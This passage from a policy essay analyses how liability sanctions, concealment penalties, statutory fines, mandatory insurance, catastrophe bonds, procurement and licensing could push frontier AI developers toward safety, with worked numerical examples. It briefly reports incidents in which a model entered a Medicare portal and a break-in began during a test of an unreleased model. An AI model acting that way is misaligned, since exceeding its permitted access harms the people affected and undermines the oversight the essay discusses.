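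sanction = harm / probability that a court holds the developer responsible

If a cyberattack does $2 billion of damage and the developer has a 5% chance of being held responsible, the sanction should be $40 billion, which is the damage divided by that probability. The 5% assumes that victims recognize half of such attacks, investigators trace a fifth of those to the right developer, and courts find the developer responsible in half of the traced cases.

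A precaution that costs $30 million a year and cuts the annual chance of this attack from 3% to 1% prevents an average of $40 million of harm a year. If the developer has to pay only for the damage, the precaution saves the developer 2% × 5% × $2 billion, or $2 million a year, so the developer won't take it. A sanction of $40 billion raises that saving to $40 million a year, so the developer takes the precaution.

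The formula depends on an accurate estimate of the probability. The right sanction is $20 billion if the probability is 10%, but $100 billion if it is 2%. Setting the sanction too high is also harmful, because a developer might withhold a useful product. When a driverless car injures someone in the street, the probability is close to 1, so no multiplier is needed.

A uniform multiplier would also punish good record-keeping. If the sanction for a $2 billion harm is $40 billion, a developer whose thorough logs raise its chance of being caught to 20% would expect to pay $8 billion. A rival that keeps almost no logs and has a 1% chance of being caught would expect to pay $400 million. A regulator could avoid this by requiring all developers to keep logs, which is a conduct rule, or by lowering the sanction for developers that report themselves.

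Current American law lowers the probability further. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that developers are generally liable only if they failed to adopt a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm, and a new technology has few such precautions. The essay proposes making AI companies pay for the harm they cause.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, favors liability because it grows with the risk without anyone rewriting the rules. In its comments on California's plans, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), LawAI adds that companies are often best placed to find cheap precautions. LawAI would let developers and their customers divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who never had a chance to negotiate.

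### When the developer can't pay

Shavell described the main limit of this approach in a 1986 article on "judgment-proof" parties, whose assets are worth less than the harm they can cause. A developer worth $10 billion loses the same amount whether a court orders it to pay $10 billion or $40 billion. In the example, the precaution would save it only 2% × 5% × $10 billion, or $10 million a year, so it wouldn't spend the $30 million even if the sanction were higher.

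If better verification let auditors and investigators raise the chance of tracing and proving such an attack from 5% to 50%, the right sanction would fall from $40 billion to $4 billion, which this developer could pay.

For the worst disasters, even that isn't enough. A catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. It could also leave nobody alive to sue and no court to hear the case, in which case the probability in the formula is zero and no sanction is large enough.

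The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases that arise from the same kind of failure as the catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still could. A simple version of the calculation is:

extra damages per case = expected harm from the catastrophe / expected number of smaller cases

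If a developer's agents create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If the same weakness leads to two smaller lawsuits a year, each should cost the developer an extra $50 million.

This attaches money to near misses, and it gives a court a real event and a living victim to consider. But the amount depends on the 1 in 10,000 estimate, which nobody can verify. If one expert put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another put it at 1 in 100,000, their estimates would justify $500 million and $5 million per case. Preventing the smaller harms also has to reduce the larger risk. BP could have paid heavily for every sprained back at Texas City without learning anything about its vents. Weil allows for this by making the damages depend on how much preventing the smaller harm would reduce the larger risk, but a jury would struggle to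 estimate that.

American law is another obstacle, because courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's own damages would be constitutional. An extra $50 million for a $1 million injury would be 50 times the victim's damages. Legislators could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness much more easily than the constitutional limit. The proposal therefore seems more promising as a supplement, for harms with obvious precursors, than as the main defence against catastrophe.

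### Making concealment cost more than disclosure

A penalty for hiding an incident follows the same logic as the sanction formula. Suppose disclosing an intrusion costs a developer $5 million in lawyers, repairs and lost customers, and a concealed intrusion has a 10% chance of coming to light. The developer expects to lose less by keeping quiet unless:

penalty for concealment > cost of disclosure / chance of exposure

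Here the chance of exposure is 10%, so the penalty must exceed $5 million / 0.1, or $50 million. If whistleblowers and auditors raised that chance to 50%, any penalty above $10 million would be enough.

Fining the developer for the intrusion itself makes concealment harder to deter. A $20 million fine for each admitted intrusion would raise the cost of disclosure to $25 million, and the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $250 million. A regulator that wants honest incident reports should therefore keep fines for reported incidents low, or impose them only when the company skipped a required precaution.

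A penalty for concealment can't make a company look for incidents it doesn't know about. Such a penalty may discourage searching, since a company can't conceal something it never found. A separate duty to monitor runs and review old logs would deal with that.

### What the statutes allow

The largest fines available under the main laws differ enormously.

| Law | Maximum fine | What the developer has to do wrong | Who can seek the fine |
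|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | Fail to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or make a false statement | California's attorney general |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Break the rules for general-purpose models, intentionally or negligently, or refuse information or access | European Commission |
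| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | Break the duties on frameworks, reports, audits and outside assessments | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |

California's $1 million maximum fine is low. If concealment has a 10% chance of exposure, the fine deters it only when disclosure would cost the company less than $100,000. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. The attorney general might be able to find several violations in one episode, such as a missing report and a breach of the company's own framework. But the penalty clause in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* covers only "large" frontier developers. Smaller companies have the same duty to report incidents but face no fine under this clause.

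The EU's maximum fine rises with a developer's revenue. A developer with €40 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to €1.2 billion, far above the $50 million in the concealment example. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

The FRONTIER bill's fines also accumulate daily. If the bill had applied to the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI's email would have come 26 days late, and the maximum fine for late reporting would have been about $26 million. After 50 days without a report, it would have reached $50 million.

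A fine that grows every day can discourage a company that has already missed the deadline from coming forward. By day 100, coming forward could mean a nearly certain $100 million fine, while staying quiet carries a 10% chance of a somewhat larger one. The bill sets only a maximum fine, so a court could impose a smaller one on a company that confesses late. A published discount would be better, because the company has to know about it before deciding whether to confess.

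The fines in the two American texts punish missing documents, late reports and broken promises, which a regulator can prove from records. None depends on how much harm a model does. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the part on outside assessment fines a developer only if it fails to hire an IVO, blocks the IVO's access, or breaks its duties to respond and publish. An IVO's judgment that a model is too risky doesn't bring a fine. If the danger is imminent, the IVO has to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can order the developer to restrict the model. Ignoring such an order could cost up to $10 million a day, according to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, and wilful violations would be a crime.

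A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would impose higher penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test with an unreleased model, so the bill probably wouldn't cover it.

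### The case for mandatory insurance

Compulsory insurance would provide money for victims even if the developer went bankrupt. It could also improve the assessment of developers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that certify them. The paper proposes relying on insurers instead, because they would be risking their own capital.

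Whether insurance makes developers more careful depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could cause an accident costing $40 billion, and a court would certainly hold it liable. A precaution costing $150 million a year would cut the annual chance of the accident from 2% to 1%.

| Developer's position | What the precaution saves it each year | Does it take the precaution? |
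|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million | No |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Full cover at a premium that follows the risk | $400 million | Yes |

Without insurance, the developer ignores the $30 billion it could never pay. When the premium follows the risk, the developer pays in advance for the whole expected loss and has a reason to reduce it. A fixed premium can be worse than no insurance because it weakens the incentive to take precautions, which is a form of moral hazard. If the precaution cost only $50 million, an uninsured developer would take it, but one paying a fixed premium would not.

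Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers reduce harm overall only if their efforts to control clients outweigh the moral hazard that cover creates. Insurers can charge risky clients more, make clients pay part of each loss, inspect them, and refuse cover or claims. Some have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws, but others have underpriced cover to win customers or encouraged clients to hide information.

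Insurers have the most to add where companies have reasons to be careless, for example because they can't pay for an accident, are racing competitors, are overconfident, or expect a government bailout. Trout finds less room for improvement with small risks and faulty products, which customers already punish, than with catastrophes that hurt people who never bought anything from the company.

For frontier AI, Trout recommends one specialized insurer that covers a few large developers, only for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. The law would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer that insures itself puts nobody else's money at risk. A broad requirement to carry small amounts of cover would achieve much less. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company,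 which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but didn't fund the research.

An insurer that covers several developers would also gain from research that makes all of them safer. LawAI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but isn't rewarded for protecting them, while an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from the lower risk to every house. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make AI companies share liability for each other's catastrophic failures. This would give them a reason to monitor one another and perhaps to form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. They would also share an interest in keeping embarrassing discoveries quiet, so a mutual would still need outside auditors.

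American nuclear power already works somewhat like this. Operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that insurance covers, all operators contribute to a common fund, up to a legal limit.

### Pricing a loss that has never happened

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. Ten years without a catastrophe would be consistent with any annual chance from zero to about 26%. The fair premium for $10 billion of cover could therefore be anywhere from zero to about $2.6 billion a year. Experts could narrow the range, but no one could check their estimates.

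The argument that insurers will price risk carefully because their own money is at stake is weaker for rare catastrophes. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, an insurer that charges almost nothing to cover it still has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. In the meantime, it will win business from more careful insurers, and its managers will collect their bonuses. When the catastrophe comes, the insurer, like the developer, may be unable to pay the damages. A government that made insurance compulsory would have to check insurers' reserves and risk estimates.

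Many insurers would rather avoid AI altogether. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the think tank CSIS attributes this reluctance mainly to a lack of information, because insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their clients' security.

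These reports are mostly about businesses that use AI, where claims will build up over time. Catastrophes caused by a developer are harder to price. Insurance therefore needs verified metrics as much as fines do, such as the detection rate from planted test events or the share of runs under monitoring. It also needs settled law, since Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers can't price a liability that no court or legislature has defined. (Freedman runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for IVOs.)

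Catastrophe bonds would avoid the danger that the insurer can't pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence. Investors would put, say, $1 billion into a separate fund that holds safe assets, and the developer would pay them interest. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the fund would pay out and the investors would lose their money. The interest rate would also show the public roughly how risky investors thought the developer was.

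The bond needs a precise trigger, which is itself a metric. A trigger based on the developer's own incident reports would let the developer decide whether investors lost their money. Deaths or property losses above a set amount would be easier to confirm, although someone would still have to show that the model caused them.

Governments could also insure the risk themselves. Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay a compulsory fee to a government programme for every training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. An auditor could check much of this figure against bills, but it is a crude guide to risk. If the fee depended on nothing else, two developers that used the same effective compute would pay the same amount, even if only one monitored its agents. Such a fee would discourage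 large training runs without making any particular run safer.

### Publicity, purchasing and permission to operate

Publicity doesn't require proof of fault. A newspaper can report that a company got a C for safety, and the company can explain why it disagrees. A mistaken grade usually does modest, reversible harm, so metrics that a court would never accept can still be useful for publicity.

A customer also doesn't have to prove that a developer broke a law before buying from someone else. A government department could refuse to buy from developers that no licensed IVO has assessed, or require the right to inspect logs. The department needs only a reasonable basis for preferring one bidder, so a test that ranks developers correctly is enough. A developer that loses a $200 million contract with a 20% profit margin loses $40 million in profit, which is 40 times the maximum fine for one violation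 in California. But government purchasing rules don't affect developers that don't want government contracts.

Some states want to give verified developers an advantage in court instead. Hadfield and Freedman describe an Ohio bill under which a developer that submits to an IVO's verification would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, unless the victim proves otherwise. LawAI reports that Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a developer's defence without fully protecting it. By the sanction formula, a certificate that halves a developer's chance of losing in court also halves its expected damages. Such a large reward for passing an audit makes sense only if certified developers are much safer.

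Permission to operate can depend on anything from a form to a full assessment. The FRONTIER bill would ban large developers from building or running frontier models unless they register with the government and pay a fee, and would fine them $10,000 a day for failing to do so. Anyone could check the public list of registered companies, but registration would be almost no evidence of safety.

A stronger version would make a wide release depend on the results of a limited one. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator either allow release or require a trial with a limited number of users, then use the results to decide whether the model can go to everyone. They argue that this works better than taxing developers for harm, because a developer responds to the harm it expects. If the public puts the chance of disaster at 2% and the developer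 puts it at 0.2%, a tax on harm has only a tenth of the intended effect. The regulator can't correct for this without knowing what the developer believes.

The trial has to be large enough to reveal something. In their model, the chance that it produces useful information is:

(users in the trial / users needed for certainty)^α

The exponent α is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that small trials are more likely to be informative. If a trial needs a million users to be certain of being informative and α is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of being informative, and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance. The paper is a preprint, and its result assumes that the regulator's beliefs about the risk are the right ones to act on. A release condition also wouldn't have covered the model that entered the Medicare portal, because OpenAI never intended to release that model.

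The strongest condition is an order to suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, although Congress had passed no AI law. It also describes a draft bill from Anthropic under which only a federal judge could suspend a model. The FRONTIER bill would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. To extend the suspension, the Secretary would need a written finding that states its factual basis, and would need a new finding to renew the order after another 90 days.
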